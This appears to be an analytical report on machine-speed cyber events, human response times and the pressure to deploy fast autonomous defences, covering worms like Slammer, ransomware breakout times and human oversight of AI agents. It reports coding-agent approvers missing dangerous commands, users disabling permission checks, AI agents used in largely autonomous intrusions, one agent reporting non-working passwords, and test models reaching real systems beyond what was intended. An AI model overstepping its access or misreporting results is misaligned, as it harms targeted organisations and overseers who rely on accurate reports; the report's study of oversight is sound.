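# Human response times, machine-speed events and the pressure to deploy fast AI systems

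## The two claims and the terms they use

An intruder's software can spread from one office computer to the next in seconds. The company that owns the computers may need, say, an hour to disconnect a server, because someone has to notice the alarm, work out what it means and find a manager with the authority to take a service offline that customers use. The security firm CrowdStrike has recorded an intruder moving on from a first foothold after 27 seconds. MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) gives this figure alongside corporate responses that can take days.

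A machine-speed event is one that can do its main harm before people could detect it, decide what to do and act. This depends on how quickly the people involved can respond, so an intrusion that needs forty minutes to reach anything valuable is a machine-speed event for a company that takes an hour to respond, but not for one that takes ten minutes. The event does not have to involve AI or an enemy. Trading programs can drive a market down within minutes by setting off one another's sales, and opposing automated weapons could in theory escalate a skirmish in much the same way.

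People who write about machine-speed events often make one or both of two claims. The necessity claim is that only fast systems can answer such events. A fast system is software that acts without waiting for a person to approve each action, whether or not it uses AI. Britain's security minister made a version of this claim at an industry conference in Glasgow: "We cannot fight a machine-speed threat with human-speed bureaucracy" (Jarvis, 2026, *Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026*). The race claim is that when one party deploys fast systems for its own defence, it pushes its rivals to deploy theirs, with less testing and less human control.

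The necessity claim depends largely on the word "only" and on what counts as a fast system. A program that cuts a laptop off the network whenever it detects a password theft is a fast system, even if an engineer wrote the rule ten years ago and no AI is involved. The MalwareTech post, whose author halted the WannaCry worm in 2017, recommends such programs. It disputes a narrower claim by security vendors, that AI has brought attackers up to machine speed and that only AI can stop them. One can therefore accept that software must sometimes act without prior approval and still deny that an AI model must choose the action. Jarvis's position is harder to classify because he asked for a national capability that would find and address vulnerabilities on its own, at a speed no human can match, and much of that work would take place before any attack began.

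Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) give the fullest statement of the race claim in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*. They argue that AI speeds up combat, which leaves commanders less time to make informed decisions. Commanders then hand more decisions to AI, and combat speeds up again. Each step can be rational for the side that takes it. To show how far this might go, the paper uses a hypothetical example in which leaders accept a 10 percent chance of human extinction to avoid a 99 percent chance of losing a war. The paper describes this mechanism but doesn't measure how strongly it operates.

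Knighton (2026), the head of Britain's armed forces, described the same pressure in *Chief of Defence Staff Speech at London Tech Week*. He said that the side that adopts technology faster will win and that adversaries will not hesitate to use AI in unethical ways. He also insisted that humans would remain accountable for lethal force. His speech therefore supports the race claim's point about hurry but rejects its point about the loss of human control, at least for his own side. Two armies that buy similar software are racing only if one buys because the other did; if both buy it because it is cheap, they are adopting it in parallel.

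Either claim can be true without the other. Suppose that only automatic isolation can stop a certain kind of intrusion, and that every hospital in a country installs it. The necessity claim is then true for that intrusion, yet no hospital has made another less safe or given it a reason to skimp on testing. A race can also start without any real necessity, from a mistaken belief. Two navies convinced that the slower fleet will lose may both hurry automated weapons into service, even if armour and dispersal would have protected them just as well. Decision makers act on the vulnerability they feel, which can differ from their actual situation, as the political scientist Jervis (1978) observed of states in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. Still, necessity and racing can reinforce each other. In Hendrycks and colleagues' account, the race creates the necessity, because a defender may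 come to need a fast system that nobody would have needed had both sides held back.

### The response loop

Response time is the whole delay from the start of an event to effective action. It has four parts, since someone or something must detect the event, understand it, authorise a response and then act:

response time = time to detect + time to understand + time to authorise + time to act

The response prevents the main damage only if this sum is less than the time to harm, which is the time from the start of the event until its main damage is done.

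The sum shows why a faster detector may change very little. If a company needs one minute to detect an intrusion, ten to understand it, sixty to authorise a shutdown and four to carry it out, its response takes 75 minutes. An AI model that cut detection and understanding to zero would still leave 64. MalwareTech raises this objection against vendors who sell AI to security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's alarms. An intruder's breakout time is the time he takes to get from the first compromised machine or account to others in the same network. If that is 29 minutes and the organisation needs 30 to shut him out, he will reach them first, even if software reads the alarm in a millisecond.

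Military writers use a similar loop, which the American fighter pilot John Boyd named OODA (observe, orient, decide, act). Boyd was interested in relative speed. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* (Feldman, Dant and Massey, 2019) describes opposing forces that each try to "turn inside" the other's loop, meaning to act before the enemy has finished reacting to the last move. A pilot in a dogfight decides for himself, but in a company or a ministry the person who understands the problem often lacks the authority to act on it, so authorising deserves its own step.

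Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), has explained why defenders keep a person deciding on each action, even though this looks like the obvious step to remove. He begins the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) with security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that offensive problems are technical and defensive problems are political. An attack may fail, but a defensive action affects working systems, and a hasty firewall rule can halt a business as thoroughly as an intruder would. Success is also hard to measure, so Chismon thinks a person has to weigh each action and answer for it, as Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*.

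Three phrases describe that person's role. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, no person can intervene in time. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) traces the usual definitions to a 2012 Human Rights Watch report on robotic weapons, which used "out of the loop" only for machines that act without any human input or interaction. For events at machine speed, it is more useful to ask whether a person has time to intervene. A supervisor who needs twenty seconds to understand what is on her screen is on the loop for an event that lasts an hour but out of it for one that lasts five seconds, even though her stop button and job title are the same in both cases.

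Feldman and colleagues expect people to move gradually along this scale as the machines succeed, and they think only a treaty would prevent it. Users tend to rely more on a system that works well, so the operator becomes a supervisor and finally a "killswitch operator" beside a system that is always on.

DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, would rather drop these terms, because whether a person is in or on the loop depends on how one defines the loop. His example is adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. The driver is in the loop if the loop is driving the car, but on it if the loop is keeping a distance from the next vehicle, since the driver only monitors that task. The terms also set no threshold for how much the person must contribute, and they draw attention away from choices people make much earlier, when they design a system or plan its use. These complaints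 are fair, but the terms still have some use once the loop is specified. In this report, the loop is always the response to a single event, from detection to action.

### Four ways to meet a fast event

Defenders have more options than a fast machine or a slow person, and most of them involve no judgement by a machine. The necessity claim is most persuasive when those two seem to be the only options.

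If a defender prevents an event, response time doesn't matter. Intruders commonly copy login secrets from the memory of the first computer they enter and use them to log in to others. MalwareTech points to Credential Guard, a Windows feature that keeps those secrets in a separate virtual environment where intruders cannot read them, however quickly they act. But prevention requires someone to foresee the route of attack, and executives tend to regard the work of closing it as slow, expensive and disruptive.

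When prevention fails, a defender can still limit the damage and recover. A company can divide its network so that one infected machine cannot reach the rest, and it can keep copies of its data where an intruder cannot get at them. It divides the network before the event, and people can carry out the recovery afterwards at their own pace. This works only to the extent that the harm is reversible. A backup can restore a database, but it cannot make stolen medical records secret again or bring back a ship's crew who have died.

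Another option is a rule set in advance, under which a response that people have chosen triggers automatically when a stated condition is met. A circuit breaker, which pauses activity when some measured limit is crossed, is one such rule. Another is the automatic quarantine that MalwareTech recommends for alarms that are rarely false, reasoning that staff can always reconnect a computer but "can't un-ransom a network". Feldman and colleagues describe a more elaborate version on warships with the Aegis combat system. Before each deployment, a board of officers and senior enlisted crew reviews the mission and prepares packages of automated behaviour, which the captain can then activate. Machine learning may detect the condition in such a system, but people have still chosen the response.

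Some actions are safer to automate this way than others. The NCSC's framework, as Martin summarises it, judges the risk of automating an action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Isolating one clerk's laptop would usually be acceptable on all five criteria, but shutting down a hospital's network would not. Even a good rule will be triggered in circumstances nobody foresaw, and an opponent who learns its condition can trigger it deliberately.

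The remaining option is to let an AI agent, a model that chooses and carries out a series of actions with software tools, choose the response. In July 2026 Computer Weekly reported on an NCSC plan for agents that would identify weaknesses and defend against them without necessarily needing human intervention. The other options, which are prevention, recovery and rules set in advance, rely on people's judgement before or after the event, when there is time to test and debate ideas. Only the agent makes judgements during the event. Letting it do so is a larger step than automating a response, and debates about "machine-speed defence" often fail to distinguish the two.

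NCSC guidance, which DIGIT covered in August 2026, advises organisations to specify which actions an agent may take and when it should stop and seek approval. Seeking approval is a safeguard during a slow event, but during a fast one it brings back the delay that the agent was there to remove, so organisations have to rely mainly on the list of permitted actions.

The best argument for an agent is that it might cope with an attack that no rule covers, but nobody has tested it in those conditions. The Lieber Institute's *Reentering the Loop*, an essay on autonomy in combat, makes this point about weapons, arguing that unforeseeable situations may exceed what data-driven systems can comprehend and may warrant human intervention. The essay also predicts that states will take humans out of the loop anyway if national survival depends on it.

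Most defenders will combine these methods. In MalwareTech's scheme, prevention and automatic rules handle most attacks, which leaves the human team time for the few that get through. To establish the narrow form of the necessity claim, someone would therefore have to find events that happen too fast for people to respond, that prevention, recovery and rules together cannot handle, and that an agent would handle well enough to justify its mistakes.

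### The security dilemma and who might race

The logic of the race claim comes from the security dilemma, in which one side's measures for its own safety make others less safe, so they respond in kind. Jervis contrasts this with ordinary life, where a householder can put bars on the windows without alarming the neighbours. Britain before the First World War needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any such navy threatened every state with a coast to raid or trade to cut off, whether or not Britain intended it to. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* describes the result as a rational foundation for the "spiral model", in which states with compatible goals still end up in competition and even at war.

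Fast defences come in both forms. Software that isolates its owner's computers resembles the window bars, while software that can strike back at a suspected attacker resembles the navy. An agent skilled at finding flaws in its owner's network may also resemble the navy, because the same skill would find flaws in someone else's. Judging how much pressure a given defence puts on rivals requires models of racing and evidence. Jervis adds that states that a surprise attack cannot destroy have more time and more room for error, and need not match every weapon a rival acquires. The ability to withstand an attack and recover may therefore ease a race as well as reduce the harm.

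Three groups could race: AI developers, which train models and compete to release them; organisations such as banks and trading firms, which use fast systems; and states. Hendrycks and colleagues see competitive pressure on both corporations and nations, but the security dilemma in the strict sense fits states best, because no higher authority can enforce their promises of restraint. A regulator, by contrast, can require every bank in a country to test its software. Banks and developers more often hurry because they fear losing customers than because they fear attack by a competitor.

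Criminals fit the model worst. A bank and the gang that robs it may each automate in response to the other, which resembles an arms race, but the gang would still intend harm if the bank disarmed. The bank therefore has no partner for a mutual slowdown, which two states that want only to be safe might agree to.

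## How quickly people and institutions can respond

A response is in time only if the response time is shorter than the time to harm, and both vary. Some people respond faster than others, and the same person is slower when distracted. Intruders sometimes get lucky and cause harm sooner than usual. A defender whose average response time is shorter than the average time to harm can therefore still fail often, and has to plan for slow cases as well as typical ones.

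### From reflexes to institutions

Pressing a button at a signal is about the fastest deliberate response a person can make. In *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015) asked 1,469 adults in New Zealand to press a mouse button whenever a bull's-eye appeared on a screen. Participants took 231 milliseconds on average, or 213 excluding monitor and mouse delays.

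Adding a choice more than doubles response time. In a companion experiment, reported in *Age-related slowing of response selection and production* (Woods, Wyma and colleagues, 2015), 1,466 adults from the same community pressed one button for a blue P and another for an orange P or an F of either colour. They took 550 milliseconds on average, and most of the extra time went on telling the letters apart and selecting the button. They had practised, had nothing else to do and knew that another letter would appear within a couple of seconds, so half a second is close to the minimum for even a trivial decision.

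Drivers of partly automated cars are a better guide to what happens when an alarm interrupts someone. In "conditionally automated" driving, the car drives itself while the driver does something else, such as watching a video, but the driver must take over when the system reaches its limits. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on this handover and defines takeover time as the interval between the car's request and the driver's first conscious steering or braking. One analysis it cites, of 520 cases, found an average of 2.72 seconds, about five times the laboratory figure for a choice between two buttons. Averages in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and within studies a minority of drivers typically took much longer than the rest.

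Drivers taking over from an automated car need time to regain control after they first react. *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* (2022) timed the two stages separately. Drivers took an average of 3.12 seconds to react and another 3.89 seconds to regain control, though the second stage took as long as 21.2 seconds. The averages add up to about seven seconds, the same warning time that researchers commonly allow distracted drivers, which leaves no margin for anyone slower than average. Liang and colleagues recommend adding a buffer to each driver's predicted takeover time, but they also find that very long warnings worsen takeovers, partly because drivers may mistake an early request for a false alarm.

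Some cars give far less warning than this. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) describes road tests in which two vehicles prompted the driver to take over only about half a second before they left their lane. The New Zealand volunteers needed that long just to choose between two buttons. A driver who relied on the warning could not, in practice, take control in time, although the car had formally handed it over.

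Institutions are hundreds or thousands of times slower than individuals, and their delays have other causes. On 13 January 2018, Hawaii's Emergency Management Agency mistakenly warned phones across the state of an incoming ballistic missile during an internal drill. According to *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency* (2018), by the FCC, the federal communications regulator, the agency took 13 minutes to first tell the public on social media that the alarm was false, and 38 minutes to send a correction through the alert system. Officials had therefore detected and understood the mistake by the thirteenth minute, and they spent the next 25 minutes authorising and carrying out the correction.

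Fox News' *Worker who sent false missile alert believed threat was real* (2018) gives a timeline of how officials spent that time. They settled on the type of message at 8:27 and spoke for about a minute at 8:30 with the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which later said they had not needed its approval. A supervisor logged in at 8:31 to write the correction, which went out at 8:45. The phone companies relayed it within seconds, according to Inside Towers' *Lessons Learned Over Hawaii's False Missile Alert* (2018). This is only one case, but the people involved had strong reasons to hurry. A correction written in advance and a clear rule about who could send it would probably have saved more time than any improvement in detection.

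Companies under cyberattack can also be slow to respond. MalwareTech describes a process where the security team checks an alarm and declares an incident, then other departments review it and agree on a remedy. In many cases, the attackers encrypt the company's files after the incident is declared but before repairs begin. Stolen passwords also often stay valid because locking an account disrupts whoever is using it.

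### What a delay costs when the harm doubles

The cost of a delay depends on how the harm grows. A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine without human help, so every infected machine helps to infect others. On 25 January 2003 a worm called Slammer, or Sapphire, began to attack Microsoft database software. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, estimated from traffic records that the number of infected machines at first doubled every 8.5 seconds. If nothing slows such a worm, then after a delay of t seconds the number has grown by a factor of

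2^(t / 8.5)

A one-minute delay allows seven doublings, or roughly a 130-fold increase. Five minutes allow 35 doublings, which would turn one infected machine into about 34 billion, eight times the number of addresses the internet's numbering system could hold. Slammer infected at least 75,000 machines, a total that unhindered doubling would have reached in a little over two minutes.

The Slammer worm's growth slowed after about three minutes because it was running out of new targets and bandwidth. It picked addresses at random, so as it spread, more of its attempts landed on machines it had already infected. The whole worm fitted into one small packet and did not wait for a reply, so each infected machine tried an average of about 4,000 addresses a second in the early phase. Copies at the same site soon competed for the same connection, and some networks collapsed under the load. By the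 time growth slowed, however, the worm was trying 55 million addresses a second across the internet, and it infected more than 90 percent of vulnerable machines in its first ten minutes.

The formula puts the human delays on a common scale. The table also includes a delay for software, based on MalwareTech's estimate that current language models would need 20 seconds to four and a half minutes to process alarm data as long as the post itself.

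| Response | Delay | Growth of a Slammer-like worm meanwhile | Source of the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing a button at a signal | 0.23 seconds | 2 percent | Woods and colleagues |
| Choosing between two buttons | 0.55 seconds | 5 percent | Woods and colleagues |
| Taking back control of a car | 2.72 seconds | 25 percent | Liang and colleagues |
| A fast language model reading a long alarm | 20 seconds | fivefold | MalwareTech |
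| Correcting the Hawaii alert | 38 minutes | nearly all vulnerable machines infected | FCC |

Human reflexes are a small part of the problem, even against Slammer, one of the fastest worms on record. If a person could stop it by choosing between two buttons, the half-second needed to choose would hardly matter. The damage comes from the minutes or hours people take to work out what is happening and who is allowed to act. An AI model that must read and reason before acting may also be too slow for an event like this, but a simple filter would not be.

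Network operators responded quickly by ordinary standards. Within an hour many sites were blocking Slammer's traffic, which relieved the networks but protected almost no machines, because the worm had already reached them. Conditions for blocking were also unusually good, since the worm was easy to recognise and used a channel that few people needed. Blocking ordinary web traffic might have done more damage than the worm. Moore and colleagues concluded that worm defences have to be automatic.

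Slammer supports this broad form of the necessity claim, but only for stopping a worm that is already spreading. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw about six months earlier, and machines that had it were safe however fast the worm moved. A fast system was necessary only because tens of thousands of machines had not been patched.

In theory, a worm could spread even faster than Slammer. Staniford and colleagues (2004), quoted in Granneman's blog post *The math behind Flash Worms*, simulated a worm that carries a prepared list of vulnerable machines instead of searching at random. It reached 95 percent of a million machines in 510 milliseconds, less time than the New Zealand volunteers took to tell a blue P from an orange one.

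### How fast containment would have to be

Shortly before Slammer appeared, four researchers had worked out how quickly a defence must act to hold a worm back. Moore, Shannon and colleagues (2003), in *Internet Quarantine*, based their simulation on Code Red, a slower worm that had infected almost 360,000 machines over fourteen hours in 2001. They placed 360,000 vulnerable machines among the internet's 2^32 possible addresses and let each infected machine try ten random addresses a second. The spread follows a standard equation from epidemiology:

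di/dt = βi(1 − i), where β = rN / 2^32

Here i is the infected share of the vulnerable machines, r is the number of addresses each infected machine tries per second, and N is the number of vulnerable machines. The factor (1 − i) slows the worm as it spreads, because fewer uninfected machines remain. With the Code Red figures, β is about 0.00084 per second, so early in the outbreak an infected machine takes 1/β seconds, or about 20 minutes, to infect another.

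The researchers compared two defences. Under address blacklisting, the rest of the internet blocks traffic from each machine known to be infected. Under content filtering, it blocks any traffic that matches the worm's signature, whichever machine sent it. They counted a defence as fully effective if it kept infections to 1 percent of vulnerable machines after 24 hours. A worm can spread faster if its first few guesses happen to find vulnerable machines, so they ran each simulation at least 100 times and judged the defence by a bad run (the 95th percentile) instead of the average. After four hours without any defence, the worm had infected 55 percent of machines on average but 80 percent in a bad run.

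Blacklisting worked only if the system reacted in under 20 minutes because, as the equation shows, a blacklist has to cut off each infected machine before it finds a new victim. The same reasoning applied to Slammer's doubling time gives a limit of about 12 seconds. Content filtering allowed almost two hours, because a single signature stops every copy at once. But if the worm tried 1,000 addresses a second instead of ten, even filtering had to begin within about two minutes.

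Those results assume that every network takes part. When the researchers used a map of real internet connections, a fast reaction alone was no longer enough. With filters at the edge of 75 percent of customer networks and a two-hour reaction time, a worm like Code Red could still infect more than a quarter of the vulnerable machines. Filters at the 100 largest internet providers, which covered 99.7 percent of the paths between networks, did much better. But a worm that tried 100 addresses a second could still reach 18 percent of machines through the paths they missed, even when the filters reacted in less than a second.

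The simulation also favoured the defenders in other ways. It had no false alarms, and its reaction time included no separate allowance for authorising a block. Real defenders would therefore have less time than these figures suggest. Still, Moore and colleagues had in mind filters and blacklists, which are rules set in advance and need no AI agent to choose a response. These systems were also meant to help people rather than replace them. The researchers chose the 24-hour horizon as a rough minimum for specialists to develop and distribute a cure. Even that was optimistic compared with Code Red, when most owners took sixteen days to remove the flaw.

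### When one person must judge many alarms

A person who can judge one alarm in time may not be able to judge fifty. An analyst who needs five minutes per alarm can handle twelve an hour. If fifteen arrive each hour, 24 will be waiting at the end of an eight-hour shift, and the newest will wait two hours before anyone looks at it.

Delays build up even when the analyst can keep pace on average. If alarms arrive at random and some take longer than others, the usual formula for a queue with one server gives

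average time from alarm to decision = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

This comes to ten minutes with six alarms an hour, but a full hour with eleven. Even skilled analysts therefore respond slowly when their office keeps them busy almost all the time. MalwareTech blames many such backlogs on companies that switch on every available alert. Attackers can also add to the queue. Feldman and colleagues warn that an opponent who learns how a machine-learning detector sorts its inputs can swamp it with false alarms while making the real attack harder to spot.

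Reviewers can shorten the queue by spending less time on each case, but they may then lose vigilance (the ability to keep watching for something rare) or fall into automation bias (accepting a machine's advice without checking it). Feldman and colleagues name trust in the Patriot missile system as a factor in its attacks on friendly forces in Iraq. In *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano (2026) expect officers to question military AI less as it proves fast and consistent, but they give no data.

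Better data come from people who supervise AI coding agents. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with the company's coding agent, which can ask its user's permission before it runs a command. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behavior it would measure. Once in each session, the vendor replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and fell to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

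The fall looks like a loss of vigilance, although testers who got through 50 requests may have been hastier to begin with. Fatigue cannot be the main reason people approved the dangerous command, since more than four in five did so even when they were fresh. The experiment doesn't show whether they failed to read the command or read it and trusted the agent.

There are reasons to expect better results elsewhere. The testers had little to lose because they were not working on their own projects. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it published the study to explain why it was replacing most permission requests with an automated check. A bank's engineers, working on the bank's own systems, would probably refuse more, but they would have to do almost four times as well as the testers to reach 50 percent.

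Records of real use show a similar pattern. Users of the coding agent approve 97 percent of its permission requests. The company earlier reported 93 percent, and Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* cites that figure as evidence that the human in the loop is not a meaningful safeguard. A high approval rate alone doesn't prove this, because most commands are harmless and deserve approval. Stronger evidence is that 62 percent of users have at some point turned off the permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

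### Whether a nominal approver is enough

Some safeguards require only that a person approve each action, regardless of how well that person can judge it. This has some value, because a named person can answer for the decision afterwards, and an approver who catches one dangerous command in seven is better than no check at all. But approval also delays every action, harmless or not, and colleagues may drop other checks because they believe someone is already looking. In a fast event, the organisation then loses time and gains very little human judgement.

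Defenders of human review can reply that the job is at fault, not the people. Developers receive dozens or hundreds of permission requests a day, often in the middle of other work. When the same agent asks for approval of a whole plan, users reject 39 percent of plans, compared with 3 percent of single requests. They may reject many plans because they dislike the approach rather than because they see a danger, but they are evidently reading them. Experience also seems to help. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* (2026) describes experienced users who let the agent run for long periods but interrupt it more often when something looks unusual. They have moved from being in the loop to being on the loop, and may supervise better as a result.

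The evidence from driving and from Hawaii supports part of this reply. Drivers with adequate warning take over more safely than drivers in a rush. Training and a ready-made message could have removed much of the 25-minute delay after Hawaii's officials knew the alarm was false. Filtering should also help by shortening the queue. If software handles five of every eleven alarms, the average wait in the earlier example falls from an hour to ten minutes.

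However, a reviewer cannot catch anything that the filter wrongly discards, and Annett and Giordano note that how a system ranks and frames information constrains the judgement of the person who receives it. Better displays and training also cannot give people more time than the event allows. A driver with half a second's warning will usually fail however good the dashboard is, and no display would have let an administrator stop Slammer once it was spreading. The reply is therefore right about events that leave people minutes or hours to respond, provided that they face a few substantial questions. For faster events, people have to exercise their judgement beforehand, when they write the rule. Anthropic is moving most users to automated checks but still advises them to review high-stakes changes to working systems themselves.

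An organisation can measure how good its approvers are by repeating the vendor's test. It can plant a few dangerous requests among the real ones, prevent them from running, and count how many its staff refuse.

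## Cyber attacks: whether defenders need AI agents of their own

Slammer spread without anyone directing it, but a person usually directs the intrusions that cost companies most. Criminals long ago automated the first step, getting into some computer somewhere. They still do most of the rest by hand, according to Marcus Hutchins, the security researcher who wrote the MalwareTech post. AI agents could take over that manual work. Whether defenders would then need agents of their own depends on which steps would get faster and what else could stop the attacks.

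### An intrusion and the response to it

In a ransomware attack, criminals encrypt a company's files and demand money for the key. A typical attack begins when an employee opens a malicious attachment, which gives the intruder control of one office computer. That computer is of little use by itself, so the intruder searches it for passwords that work elsewhere. When someone logs on to a Windows machine remotely, the machine may keep a scrambled version of the password, called a hash, in the memory of a program called lsass.exe. Many systems accept the hash in place of the password, so the intruder doesn't have to unscramble it. If a technician has recently logged on with an administrator's account to fix a problem, the intruder can use that account as well.

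The breakout occurs when the attacker uses a login found on the first computer to access a second. He searches each new machine for more logins until he can take over a domain controller, a server that manages accounts and permissions for the whole network. From there he can encrypt every computer at once and demand a much larger ransom.

Defenders have their best chance of stopping an intruder early, when he copies password hashes. Security software can detect the copying, and the alarm is rarely false because ordinary users almost never do this by accident. In many companies, though, the computer stays connected while staff review the alarm. Disconnecting it doesn't stop the intruder if the stolen passwords still work, because he can continue from a second computer while analysts wipe the first. To remove him, defenders have to disconnect every computer he controls and lock and replace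 every password he stole.

### What the 29-minute average leaves out

CrowdStrike (2026) put the average breakout time for criminal intrusions in 2025 at 29 minutes and the fastest at 27 seconds. In one case, the intruder began copying data out within four minutes of getting in. CrowdStrike sells security software and says in its announcement that security teams must operate faster than the adversary to win, so it has a commercial reason to stress speed. The figures may still be right, since the company sees many intrusions, but they are easy to misread.

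An average breakout time doesn't show how many intruders are fast. Suppose nine out of ten intruders break out after 10 minutes and the tenth takes 200. The average is 29 minutes, but a company that needs 20 minutes to contain an intruder will be too slow to stop nine of the ten. With a different spread around the same average, that company might stop most of them.

The figure also leaves out intruders who never reached a second machine, including those whom good defences stopped at once, because they have no breakout time. It covers criminals but not state espionage. Breakout time also does not measure how long an intruder takes to do harm. An intruder who has just reached a second computer may still need hours to find the domain controller, so a company that takes longer than 29 minutes to respond can still prevent the worst damage. One who wants only the files on the first computer never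 has to break out, so a company can respond within 29 minutes and still lose data.

### How much of the work AI does

Reports that attackers "use AI" cover very different things. CrowdStrike says that AI-enabled adversaries increased their activity by 89 percent in a year. Its examples include a North Korean group that used AI to invent false identities and criminals who used AI-written scripts to help steal passwords, but people ran those operations. The figure suggests that more attackers are using AI, but it doesn't measure how much they let AI decide.

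Anthropic's threat reports describe more autonomous attacks. In August 2025 the company disclosed that one attacker had used its coding agent against 17 organisations. SmarterArticles' *No Attacker, No Provider* (2026) recounts that the agent helped him break into networks, steal medical and bank records and write ransom demands, some for more than half a million dollars. That November, Anthropic described a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used the agent against about thirty targets and broken into a few. The company estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work and that people stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. The agent sometimes reported passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results.

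Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes the use of AI at an earlier stage of an attack. Google found an attacker with a zero-day exploit, a way to use a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about, and believes the attacker developed it with AI. The attacker planned to use it widely, but Google thinks that finding the exploit may have prevented this. In a case like this, AI can take days to prepare the attack, and ordinary software can then carry it out at full speed.

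AI models have also broken into systems when nobody meant them to. Martin reports that during security tests in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems, in most cases by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords.

### Hutchins's case against AI defenders

Writing in September 2026, Hutchins first argues that automated attacks are not new. The Morris worm of 1988 infected a tenth of the internet in under a day. Emotet, a network of hijacked computers that police took down in January 2021, had infected 1.6 million machines, partly by replying to unanswered messages in its victims' inboxes. Hutchins thinks even the manual part of an intrusion could be automated without AI, because the route from one computer to the whole network varies so little that a simple script could follow it. He thinks criminals haven't bothered to write one because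 they already succeed often enough. If he is right, intrusions could speed up sharply at any time, even without AI.

He also argues that breakout times were falling before generative AI was available to most people. CrowdStrike's annual averages were 98 minutes in 2021, 84 in 2022, 62 in 2023, 48 in 2024 and 29 in 2025. ChatGPT was released at the end of November 2022, so it can hardly explain the first fall, and agents able to run an intrusion came later. But the latest fall, of 40 percent, is also the largest in percentage terms. Attackers' use of AI could account for some of it, but so could improvements in conventional criminal tools, and the averages don't show how much each contributed.

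Hutchins's central argument is that if repair takes 30 minutes, a company can't stop an intruder who breaks out in 29, however fast its triage (sorting real alarms from false ones). That is right for those times, but other companies' times differ. If triage takes 15 minutes and repair takes 20, a company needs 35 minutes, which is too slow to stop an intruder who breaks out in the average 29. Cutting triage to one minute reduces the total to 21, which is fast enough. Hutchins accepts that faster triage would help if it stayed accurate, but he objects that vendors sell it as a substitute for measures that would make triage less urgent.

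Those measures, which MalwareTech sets out, block the intrusion at each step, and none of them needs AI:

| Intruder's step | What can stop it |
|---|---|
| Copies password hashes from the first computer | Credential Guard keeps them out of his reach |
| Keeps working on that computer after the alarm | Security software quarantines the computer and locks the account automatically |
| Tries the same local administrator password on other machines | LAPS, a Windows tool, gives each machine a different one |
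| Connects to neighbouring computers | Segmentation and firewall rules stop office computers from talking to each other |
| Waits for a powerful account to log on | Domain administrators never log on to staff computers |

Most security software can automatically quarantine a computer by disconnecting it from the network. Hutchins doubts that a wrongly disconnected employee could have done anything in a few minutes that would be worth risking the whole network. Automatic quarantine also changes his own calculation, because the repair no longer takes 30 minutes for the alarms that quarantine covers. Judging ambiguous alarms is still slow, and an AI model might be useful there.

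### What changed in the autumn of 2026

Hutchins wrote that AI-automated attacks were still extremely rare, so nobody could know whether AI defenders would beat them. On 24 November, however, the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) warned of attackers using "agentic offensive frameworks". Developers originally built this software, which lets AI agents run an attack, so that security teams could test their own defences. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that the agency had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers run the frameworks on cheap open models or on illegally resold access to commercial ones. One framework, Artex, was reportedly behind a break-in at the European Commission in October. Such attacks could still be a small share of the total, but it no longer seems safe to call them extremely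 rare.

The same post supports his remedy. The NCSC found that none of the weaknesses was new, that the tools gave attackers only what a typical criminal would already have, and that good practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. The frameworks are also noisy, which makes them easy to detect, though later ones may be stealthier. Their advantage is persistence, which means that a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years can now be found in minutes. A company that follows most, but not all, basic security practices is therefore less protected than it used to be.

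A laboratory test in December was stronger evidence against Hutchins's view. He had argued that AI attackers were weak, citing a trial by the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models. In that trial, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview took over a deliberately vulnerable, undefended network in only three of ten attempts. Hutchins put the cost of each success at $8,000 to $42,000, enough for a criminal to hire several people instead.

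AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports on a much harder target. Zero Energy simulates the network of a company that does sensitive research, and its builders did not plant a way in. It has signed or encrypted internal traffic, a separate workstation for administrators and automated protection on its computers. The models started with a connection to the network but no login, and had to gain administrative control of the research systems. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs and GPT-6 Astra in all eleven that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Both successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools. Hutchins's claim that AI merely automates well-documented techniques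 no longer holds for the strongest models.

However, AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a router error gave the models more access than AISI intended. The range also had no security team, human or AI, to respond to alarms. Credential Guard, Hutchins's main example of prevention, was off because it did not work well inside the simulation. The trial therefore cannot show how the models would have fared against his full set of measures.

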